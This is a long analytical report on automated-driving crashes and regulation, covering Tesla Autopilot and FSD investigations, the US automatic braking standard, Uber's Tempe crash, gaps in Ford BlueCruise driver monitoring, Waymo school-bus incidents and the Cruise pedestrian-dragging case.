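On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot driver assistance hit a crash attenuator, an energy-absorbing barrier in front of the end of a concrete wall, on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The driver died. According to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations Today's ADAS Systems* (2020), the car had been following another vehicle about 25 metres ahead at 64 to 66 mph, with its cruise control set to 75 mph.

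About 5.9 seconds before impact, the steering system began to turn the car left, into the paved triangle between the main road and an exit lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead, and the car began to accelerate towards its set speed. It was then travelling at 61.9 mph, 114 metres from the attenuator. Steady braking at about 3.3 metres per second squared, less than half of what emergency braking can achieve, would have stopped it in that distance.

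The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to Autopilot's limitations, which led it to steer the car into the triangle, and to a distracted driver who did not respond. Tesla had not designed the collision avoidance system to detect attenuators, so a lower braking threshold alone might not have helped. The cruise control still sped the car up because it detected no vehicle ahead.

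The Philadelphia data suggest a milder version of the same behaviour. The Ford slowed from 71.1 to 70.7 mph, then gained 1.6 mph in the 1.2 seconds before impact, after the Genesis had disappeared from the data. The driver was not pressing the accelerator. The NTSB describes the speed as steady and does not explain the increase, but the increase fits a cruise control returning to its set speed. It made little difference to the impact.

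These systems required strong evidence to brake but very little to accelerate. Designers could make a car hold its speed briefly after it stops detecting the vehicle ahead, especially if that vehicle has just swerved. Holding speed would cause fewer problems than emergency braking if the road turned out to be clear, though it would not have saved the Ford without much earlier detection.

### When cameras are impaired

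An empty list of objects is good evidence of a clear road only if the sensors are working well. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an obstacle in the lane. If a camera that detects 99% of obstacles finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. If glare has reduced the camera's detection rate to 20%, the chance is still about 1 in 1,250. The software therefore has to estimate the cameras' current detection rate as well as track the objects they detect.

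NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a partial automation system despite its name, adequately detects impaired visibility. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla introduced software to do this when it switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Without radar, the car has no other type of long-range sensor to compensate when sun, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

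NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It had identified four crashes in reduced visibility, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. By the time the evaluation closed, the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. It described the suspected defect as a failure to detect the impaired state and warn the driver appropriately.

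On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, EA26002 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether the system can detect reduced visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond. It would also evaluate Tesla's changes to the detection software, which might have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

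The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation. FOX 13 Seattle reports that the agency was also examining whether six more crashes were connected. Electrek notes that Tesla may have under-reported such crashes. The known cases can show how the system fails, but they can't be used to calculate its failure rate per mile driven in fog or glare.

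An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, but it is not a finding that the vehicles are defective. NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July. As of early December 2026, the agency had apparently neither closed the investigation nor announced a recall as a result.

A warning about impaired cameras involves the same trade-off as a warning about an obstacle. If the car alerts the driver at every patch of glare, the driver may start to ignore the alerts, but if it waits until the cameras are almost blind, the driver may have only a second or two to find and avoid a hazard.

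### The new US standard for automatic braking

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning on all new cars and other light vehicles. It sets minimum performance requirements that did not exist when Ford built the two Mach-Es. The NTSB summarises the main ones as follows:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph.
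- Between 62 and 90.1 mph, it must brake automatically, but the standard does not specify by how much it must reduce the impact speed.
- It must avoid hitting pedestrians at speeds up to 45.4 mph.
- The vehicle requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights.

The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia were both travelling faster than 62 mph. The new standard would have required their brakes to activate, but the cars could still have hit the stopped vehicles. The NTSB estimates that a car needs to start braking about 146 feet (45 metres) away to stop from 62 mph. If a car travelling at 74 mph braked equally hard from the same distance, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, hitting it at 39 mph instead of 74 mph would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

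This benefit depends on the manufacturer using the same braking distance at speeds where the standard does not require it. The NTSB calls the possible benefit speculative, but also concludes that the standard addresses the conditions in both crashes. At the 45 mph speed limit in Philadelphia, the requirement would have been much stricter: the car would have had to avoid the Elantra completely.

The legal deadline for most manufacturers to meet the US automatic emergency braking standard for light vehicles is still 1 September 2029. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) kept that date, with an extra year for small manufacturers and companies that complete or modify vehicles. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The delay will take effect only if the agency adopts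 a final rule after a public comment period.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, argued that avoiding every collision at up to 62 mph is not practicable with available technology. It also warned that cars would brake earlier than the drivers behind them expect, causing rear-end collisions. A legal challenge to the standard is on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. In March 2026, the government told the court it was preparing to give manufacturers more time for the "challenging aspects of the standard".

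Some evidence supports the technical objection. NHTSA reports in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. These results suggest that many current cars would not comply, but they don't establish that manufacturers could not meet the standard by 2029.

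Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the two-year delay unnecessary because manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The group also cites NHTSA's estimate that the standard would save hundreds of lives and prevent thousands of injuries a year. The delay could therefore lead to avoidable deaths and injuries, even if some manufacturers need the time.

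However, the number of cars with automatic braking is weak evidence that they can meet the standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The two Mach-Es had it too. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether these systems can stop a car at higher speeds and in the dark.

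Manufacturers can make cars brake for more real obstacles by improving detection or by lowering the confidence threshold. Better detection can reduce both misses and false alarms, while a lower threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. NHTSA is asking for data on unnecessary braking as well as on performance. A successful stop in a test could result from either change, so testers need both kinds of data to tell whether the car recognises obstacles better or just brakes more readily.

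## Why did the human supervisors not catch the error?

In Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia, the software did not brake in time, which left the person in the driver's seat as the last safeguard. In all three cases, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had a chance to respond. Cameras inside the cars recorded where the three people were looking.

### What the Tempe operator was doing

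About 15 minutes before the drive, the operator took a phone out of her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. Streaming records show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving system. But the tablet's log shows she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes.

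The car was moving for 31.5 of the 39 minutes it spent on public roads. According to the NTSB, the operator spent 34% of that moving time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres. It came on the first lap, on the section of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened.

She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and lasted 5 seconds. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

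The NTSB also estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to brake fully in time to stop. When the radar detected the pedestrian, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers mostly watch their own lane. It reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact. To stop in time, a driver would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of that point, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar detection.

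The lower end of that range leaves little time, since drivers often need 1.5 seconds or more to react. Someone who noticed the pedestrian only on the straight might not have stopped completely, but could still have slowed enough to soften the impact or let her get clear. Visibility was good enough for a driver to see her. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes, standing with a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 metres) away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test is better evidence that the pedestrian was visible than that a driver would have noticed her at once.

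### One operator and few checks

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a simpler tablet for the notes, so that it could run more cars. The Tempe operator switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

The second person had also been a safeguard, able to spot a hazard or notice that the driver was looking at a phone. The remaining operator had more to do and had to look away from the road to make notes. The NTSB considered the loss of the second person especially serious because Uber had already switched off Volvo's automatic braking and restricted its own.

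The work was also repetitive. The operator had driven the test loop 73 times in autonomous mode and, according to the NTSB's operations report, had supervised the automation for a total of 152 hours. Her usual shift ran from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. Uber required a break only after 4.5 hours of continuous driving.

Uber banned operators from using hand-held phones, and the inward-facing cameras could have shown whether they complied. Managers said they spot-checked the recordings, but the company could not document how often. It told investigators that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

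Uber made few checks, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Its written policy called for dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The Tempe site employed 254 operators at the time of the crash, so 18 cases would be a substantial number even if they came from several sites. The true number was probably higher, because Uber usually checked only after a complaint.

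When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with no more than two hours between breaks. A new camera system detected when the person in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds and immediately sent an alert to the operator in the car and a report to a supervisor, so a lapse could be corrected during the drive. The old cameras had mainly helped Uber establish afterwards what an operator had done.

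### Why people stop watching a machine that usually works

The NTSB cites evidence of automation complacency from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so making the software more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to catch its errors.

A supervisor's own experience is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose a test car needs rescuing once in every 200 laps. The chance that an operator completes 73 laps without ever having to rescue it is

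(1 − 1/200)⁷³ ≈ 69%

Most operators with that much experience would therefore have learned that nothing happens when they look away. At the same rate, the fleet's roughly 50,000 laps would have included about 250 such cases, so the company could have known the risk much better than any operator.

Rare hazards are also harder to see. In its BlueCruise report, the NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people briefly watched road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In an earlier experiment where half the scenes contained a hazard, people needed only about a quarter to half a second of video to reach 80% accuracy. The two results are not directly comparable, because clip lengths in the earlier experiment were adjusted to keep accuracy at 80%.

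The participants were also not supervising a car, and a driver who watches the road continuously sees far more than a brief clip. But real emergencies are much rarer than one scene in a hundred. The experiment best matches someone who glances up from a screen expecting an empty road, as the driver in San Antonio did.

According to the NTSB, numerous studies have found that ordinary drivers, too, are more likely to handle phones or in-car screens when using partial automation than when driving manually, and that they look away for longer. The NTSB separates unintentional lapses, such as mind-wandering, from deliberate misuse. The Tesla driver in the Mountain View crash, who had been playing a game on his phone, is an example of deliberate misuse.

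The Tempe operator's conduct doesn't fit neatly into either category. The NTSB called her distraction both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. Her show was already playing before the car reached a public road, so boredom during that trip cannot explain why she started it. Months of uneventful laps may have made watching seem safe. The evidence is consistent with that explanation but can't establish it for one person.

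### Why a late alert does not help

An alert has to leave enough time for the driver to look up, understand the situation and act, and then for the car to slow down. The NTSB cites average response times of 1.5 to 2 seconds from a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, in which hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds before a potential collision, just after the drivers had looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded faster and had no collisions, while those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds responded more slowly and crashed more often.

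The time an alert must allow is the response time plus the braking distance divided by the initial speed, which works out as

response time + speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The next table applies this to the three crashes, assuming the driver responds in 1.5 to 2 seconds and then brakes fully, at 0.92 g in Tempe and 1 g for the Fords.

| Crash | Speed | Alert needed to stop in time | Actual collision alert |
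|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 44.8 mph | 2.6 to 3.1 s before impact | 0.2 s before impact |
| San Antonio | 74.7 mph | 3.2 to 3.7 s before impact | No record of one |
| Philadelphia | 72 mph | 3.1 to 3.6 s before impact | Requested in the last 0.2 s; may not have sounded |

Uber's system first detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had sounded the alert then, instead of a second later, the car would probably have hit the pedestrian before the operator could brake. The simulator estimates may be optimistic, because participants were driving manually, and someone watching a show with their hands off the wheel could take longer. Steering away can take less time than stopping, but the driver has to know which way is clear.

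An early alert can fail too. Eight seconds before the San Antonio crash, the Ford warned its driver that he was not watching the road. The stationary Honda was about 270 metres ahead and already in view, so he had more than twice the time he needed to stop. But the alert was only a prompt to look up and did not indicate that there was a car in his lane. He soon went back to looking mostly at the screen.

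### How drivers got past Ford's monitoring

BlueCruise's driver monitoring camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the car gives an alert after the driver looks away for 5 continuous seconds. If the first alert is only a message on the display, a second one with sound follows 3 seconds later.

In San Antonio, the driver told police and Ford that he had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. The system recorded his last 5 seconds:

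| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

He spent 4 of the 5 seconds looking at the screen, but each glance at the road reset the timer. The system therefore treated him as attentive, though the NTSB judged these glances too short for him to recognise the stopped car. Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert. Each of his last three looks at the screen was also shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices, but together they were long enough to be dangerous.

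The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. This seems slightly too high, because it includes all of a long glance that led to an alert 29 seconds before impact, and most of that glance must have happened before the 30-second period began. Within the period itself, he still looked away for at least 10 seconds.

Euro NCAP has a stricter test. To earn its top ratings, a car must respond when the driver's glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have reset it. It is less clear whether such a system would have alerted him in time, because Ford's detailed record begins only 5 seconds before the crash, and he may have reset the count by looking ahead for 2 seconds shortly before that.

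The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness in driver monitoring. The driver had received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before the crash, but for the final 5 seconds the system classified her as looking at the windshield. A photograph from the system's camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows her facing forward and holding a rectangular object that resembles a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

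To test whether the system could have missed a phone there, investigators put another driver in the same model of car and matched the positions of the seat, the wheel and the driver's arms. They asked him to look at markers on the windshield and dashboard, then at a phone held upright and sideways on top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time he looked at the phone, but correctly recognised when he looked at the dashboard just below the windshield. The camera is mounted on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the wheel and the windshield.

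This test shows only that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and the NTSB could not examine the phone for other activity. The agency concluded that she was likely using a phone, partly because she did not react to a hazard directly ahead of her.

Alcohol is another possible reason. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. A drunk driver can look straight at the road and still fail to respond, so better eye tracking might not have been enough. The NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that NHTSA require new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline that Congress had set for a rule on this technology.

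For driver monitoring, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require all new cars capable of partial automation to meet three conditions, and asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles:

- The system must warn drivers when short glances away add up over a longer period.
- It must distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone or other object in the same line of sight.
- Its alerts must use more than one signal, such as sound and a display, and come early enough to keep the time spent looking away short.

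Better monitoring systems seem technically feasible. Euro NCAP already tests for phones held in the upper part of the steering wheel and expects an alert after 3 seconds of looking away, not 5. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The NTSB considers Ford's camera better than systems that only check whether the driver's hands are moving the wheel. But none of these systems measures attention directly, and a camera that tracks only the eyes can miss a daydreaming driver.

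### Waymo's remote workers and the school buses

Waymo employs remote staff to help its driverless taxis, as Cruise did when it ran a robotaxi service. In remote assistance, a worker gives the car information or advice while the software continues to drive. A worker who answers the software's requests for help can resolve only the problems it flags, and nothing prompts it to flag an error it has made with high confidence.

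In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past a bus that was letting students off. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. It asked the company to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall.

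Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, attributes the problem to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could then drive on while the stop arm was still out. The software had identified the bus as a vehicle to yield to, so the error was in prediction and planning, not detection.

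The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which Waymo updated between 5 and 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The incidents continued after the update. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

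Here the software initially took a safe action, then abandoned it because of human advice. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the worker answered. No one was hit. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker gave the wrong answer, so it is unclear whether the main problem was carelessness, a poor view of the bus or the design of the task.

Waymo could reduce the danger by making the car treat a remote answer as evidence, not as permission. Suppose the software is 90% confident that a bus is displaying active signals, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the worker answers "No" and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that the signals are active is

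(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

A one-in-three chance of driving past a loading school bus is far too high when the car could wait a little longer instead. It could ask a second worker, or stay put until its cameras no longer detect flashing lights. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo's actual error rates for this question are not public.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency will examine why the incidents continued and has replaced its earlier investigation with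 the new one.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied that it has had no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a car can pass a bus without being cited. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had apparently not announced a result, and the NTSB had not published a probable cause for the Austin incidents.

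The recall's explanation also does not fully account for the January case. The fault that Waymo described made cars drive on because their software judged that they were blocking a bus, whereas this car drove on after a person gave it false information. Even if a software update fixed that fault, a car could still drive on when a person gave it false information.

### Who should take the blame?

The NTSB's probable-cause statement on the Tempe crash listed the operator's distraction first but also named Uber's failures. Prosecutors charged only the operator, with negligent homicide, in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

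The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this kind of outcome is common when automated systems fail. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car built to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. When the nearest human takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control, they become a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology and its makers. Her main examples are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

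Much of the Tempe evidence supports her argument. Uber designed a car that would not brake hard in most emergencies and relied on one operator to intervene. It gave her a monotonous job of a kind people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and rarely checked the recordings. The operator made none of these decisions, but she was the only person convicted.

One objection is that the driver's control was not very limited, since she could brake or steer at any time. Her training had covered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and she knew that phones were forbidden. Her position also differed from that of a pilot who misreads confusing instruments, because she was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that if she had been watching the road, she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

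Elish's defenders can answer that an operator may be able to brake but unable to stay alert for hours. This is persuasive for a momentary lapse, but weaker for a decision to start a show before the drive. Still, even if each operator could avoid that choice, a company with many operators can predict that some will make it. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, so it had good reason to expect that others would.

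Another reply is that blaming one party more does not require blaming the other less. The operator can be fully responsible for watching her phone, and Uber fully responsible for running tests in which one person's distraction could lead to a death. The NTSB's findings are compatible with this view, and most of its safety recommendations were about companies and regulators, not individual drivers. The criminal case focused more on the operator, but this may be because prosecutors found it easier to prove one person's negligence than a crime by a company.

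Punishing the operator may deter others from using phones, but it doesn't change the job for the next operator. If Uber had dismissed her a week before the crash and changed nothing else, another operator would have driven the same loop alone, in a car with the same braking rules and a camera whose recordings managers seldom watched.

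## How did a Cruise car come to drag a pedestrian it had already hit?

On the night of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car was driving in San Francisco with no passengers or supervisor on board. Remote staff in Arizona stepped in only when the software sent them a request for help. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and a twentieth of a second later drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

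Most of the public evidence comes from a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) published as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise had hired both firms. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines scattered across the two reports and disagreed with some of their conclusions.

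### The timeline

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the right lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the road on the far side of the intersection, from right to left, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
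| −38.3 | – | Lidar detected the woman; the software classified her as a pedestrian and began tracking her |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She entered the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She left the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The software stopped tracking her reliably |
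| −0.78 | 18.4 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | – | The software classified her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software sent braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hit her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | The car began to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stopped for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

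The car came to rest with its left rear wheel on her legs. The Nissan's driver had fled.

Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which never recognised the victim as a pedestrian, Cruise's software recognised this woman at once. It tracked her for more than 30 seconds, including the whole time she crossed in front of the car, and lost track of her only after the Nissan hit her. A better classifier would therefore not have been enough to prevent what followed.

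### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

From 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, but not what would happen if the woman and the Nissan collided, so these checks did not give the car a reason to slow down.

The car reacted late after the pedestrian landed in its lane. According to Exponent, it could have avoided hitting her if its software had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The software predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before impact and sent the braking command at 0.25 seconds. The car had sped up slightly in the meantime, and braking slowed it by only 0.5 mph before it hit her.

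The published speeds allow a rough estimate of how hard the car needed to brake at different moments to stop before the point of impact. The estimate does not include the delay in the brakes.

| When braking begins | Distance left | Steady deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan first suggest a collision (−4.8 s) | 37 m | 0.6 m/s² |
| The Nissan hits her (−2.9 s) | 23 m | 1.3 m/s² |
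| She separates from the Nissan (−1.17 s) | 10 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| She lands in the car's lane (−0.78 s) | 6.6 m | 5.2 m/s² |
| The software predicts a collision with the car (−0.41 s) | 3.5 m | 10 m/s² |

Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that the software would have had 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact to request braking, since a computer should need much less time. When Cruise announced the findings, it went further and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

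Exponent's comparison of the car with a human driver is better supported. It assumes that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, for a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. Adding the two times overstates the difficulty, because a car covers less ground while braking than it would at a constant speed. But even with brakes as good as the Cruise car's, a driver would have had to respond within about 2.1 seconds to avoid hitting the pedestrian, which is near the fast end of Exponent's range. Most drivers who had not already slowed down would probably have hit her, though some would have done so at a lower speed.

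Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent excuses the late braking because a human could not have reacted in time, although companies promote automated cars partly for their sensors and fast reactions. He also argues that a careful driver would have been going more slowly. While the woman was in its lane, the Cruise car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary to protect the pedestrian. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with this rule, but the words "other action" leave some room for argument.

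If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph after the pedestrian left its lane instead of speeding up, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of impact when she landed, about twice the actual distance. Braking at 1.4 metres per second squared would then have been enough to stop in time.

Cruise employees called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. The software doesn't have to calculate where the person will land, because it can slow down whenever that is uncertain.

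Koopman's case is stronger than Cruise's on this point. A car that slowed whenever two other road users came close to each other would be irritating in city traffic, but it is much rarer for a pedestrian to be standing in a live lane while a car approaches without braking. Slowing gently in that situation carries little of the risk that a false emergency stop would.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

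After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the severity and selected a response, based partly on the type of object and which side of the car it had hit. The right response to the San Francisco impact was an emergency stop, after which the car would have stayed where it was. For a side impact it classified as less severe, the software selected an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving to the edge of the road.

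The software determined the point of impact from the woman's tracked position just before contact. By then she was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software recorded a side impact, though the front bumper had hit her and the left front wheel had run over her.

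The software chose to pull over mainly because it had the pedestrian's position wrong, not because the "pedestrian" label was missing. Cruise had designed the collision system to treat every object that was not a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. With the correct label but the same wrong position, the software would still have chosen to pull over. More reliable tracking might have prevented the position error. In Tempe, the main problem was a changing label.

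Exponent lists the wrong impact location as the root cause of the movement and a map error as a contributing factor. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for the manoeuvre it had chosen. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car still had to move. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the error about the impact location.

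A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car. That is plausible, but neither report describes the training data.

About two seconds after the car began to pull over, its traction control reacted to the resistance of her body. Two seconds after that, the mismatch between the left rear wheel and the other three triggered a fault response, and the car slowed to a stop. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, as quoted by The Autopian, the system had diagnosed a failed wheel speed sensor. The wheel was actually spinning on top of her leg. Without the fault response, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

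The software was therefore wrong about the car itself as well as its surroundings. It misjudged where something had hit the car, which lane the car was in and why a wheel was spinning. Standard accuracy scores for object detection could easily miss the first and last of these errors. The software's mistaken explanation for the spinning wheel happened to lead to the right action, but a different road surface or body position might not have triggered that explanation.

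A more deliberate safeguard also worked, but late. The software braked because the space in front of the car was occupied, without having to identify what was there, but it could do so only once the woman was already in the car's path.

### When pulling over adds to the danger

The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible. A car at the edge of the road is less likely to be hit from behind or to block an ambulance. But driving there has its own risks, which are greatest just after a collision, when people may be lying near or under the car.

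Koopman suggests that public pressure may have influenced the design, because San Francisco officials and residents had complained for months about Cruise cars blocking traffic. Neither report confirms this.

If waiting a minute in the lane carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a second serious crash, and dragging someone would be equally bad, moving the car would be safer only when the chance that a person is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. That confidence would be hard to justify after a collision with an object that the software presumes to be a person. Even a correctly identified side impact could leave someone lying in front of a rear wheel.

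The car contacted Cruise's remote centre, where staff could have checked what had happened, but it did not wait for an answer. A remote worker, who connected within about five seconds, later recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Koopman argues that the software should have required human approval before moving the car. Waiting for approval would have left the car blocking a lane for a while, but it would have kept the woman from being dragged, provided the worker understood what had happened. For that, the worker would have needed a view under the car, or at least of its sides, since the front cameras alone might have shown an empty road.

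Koopman also believes that a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging. The operator in Tempe failed at a different task, watching an uneventful road for hours. Noticing that the car has just run someone over takes much less vigilance, and Exponent accepts that an alert driver would not have continued without investigating. But the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. A driver who took two seconds to react to the impact would have braked just after the car started moving again, so the woman might still have been dragged a short way.

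### What the redactions leave unknown

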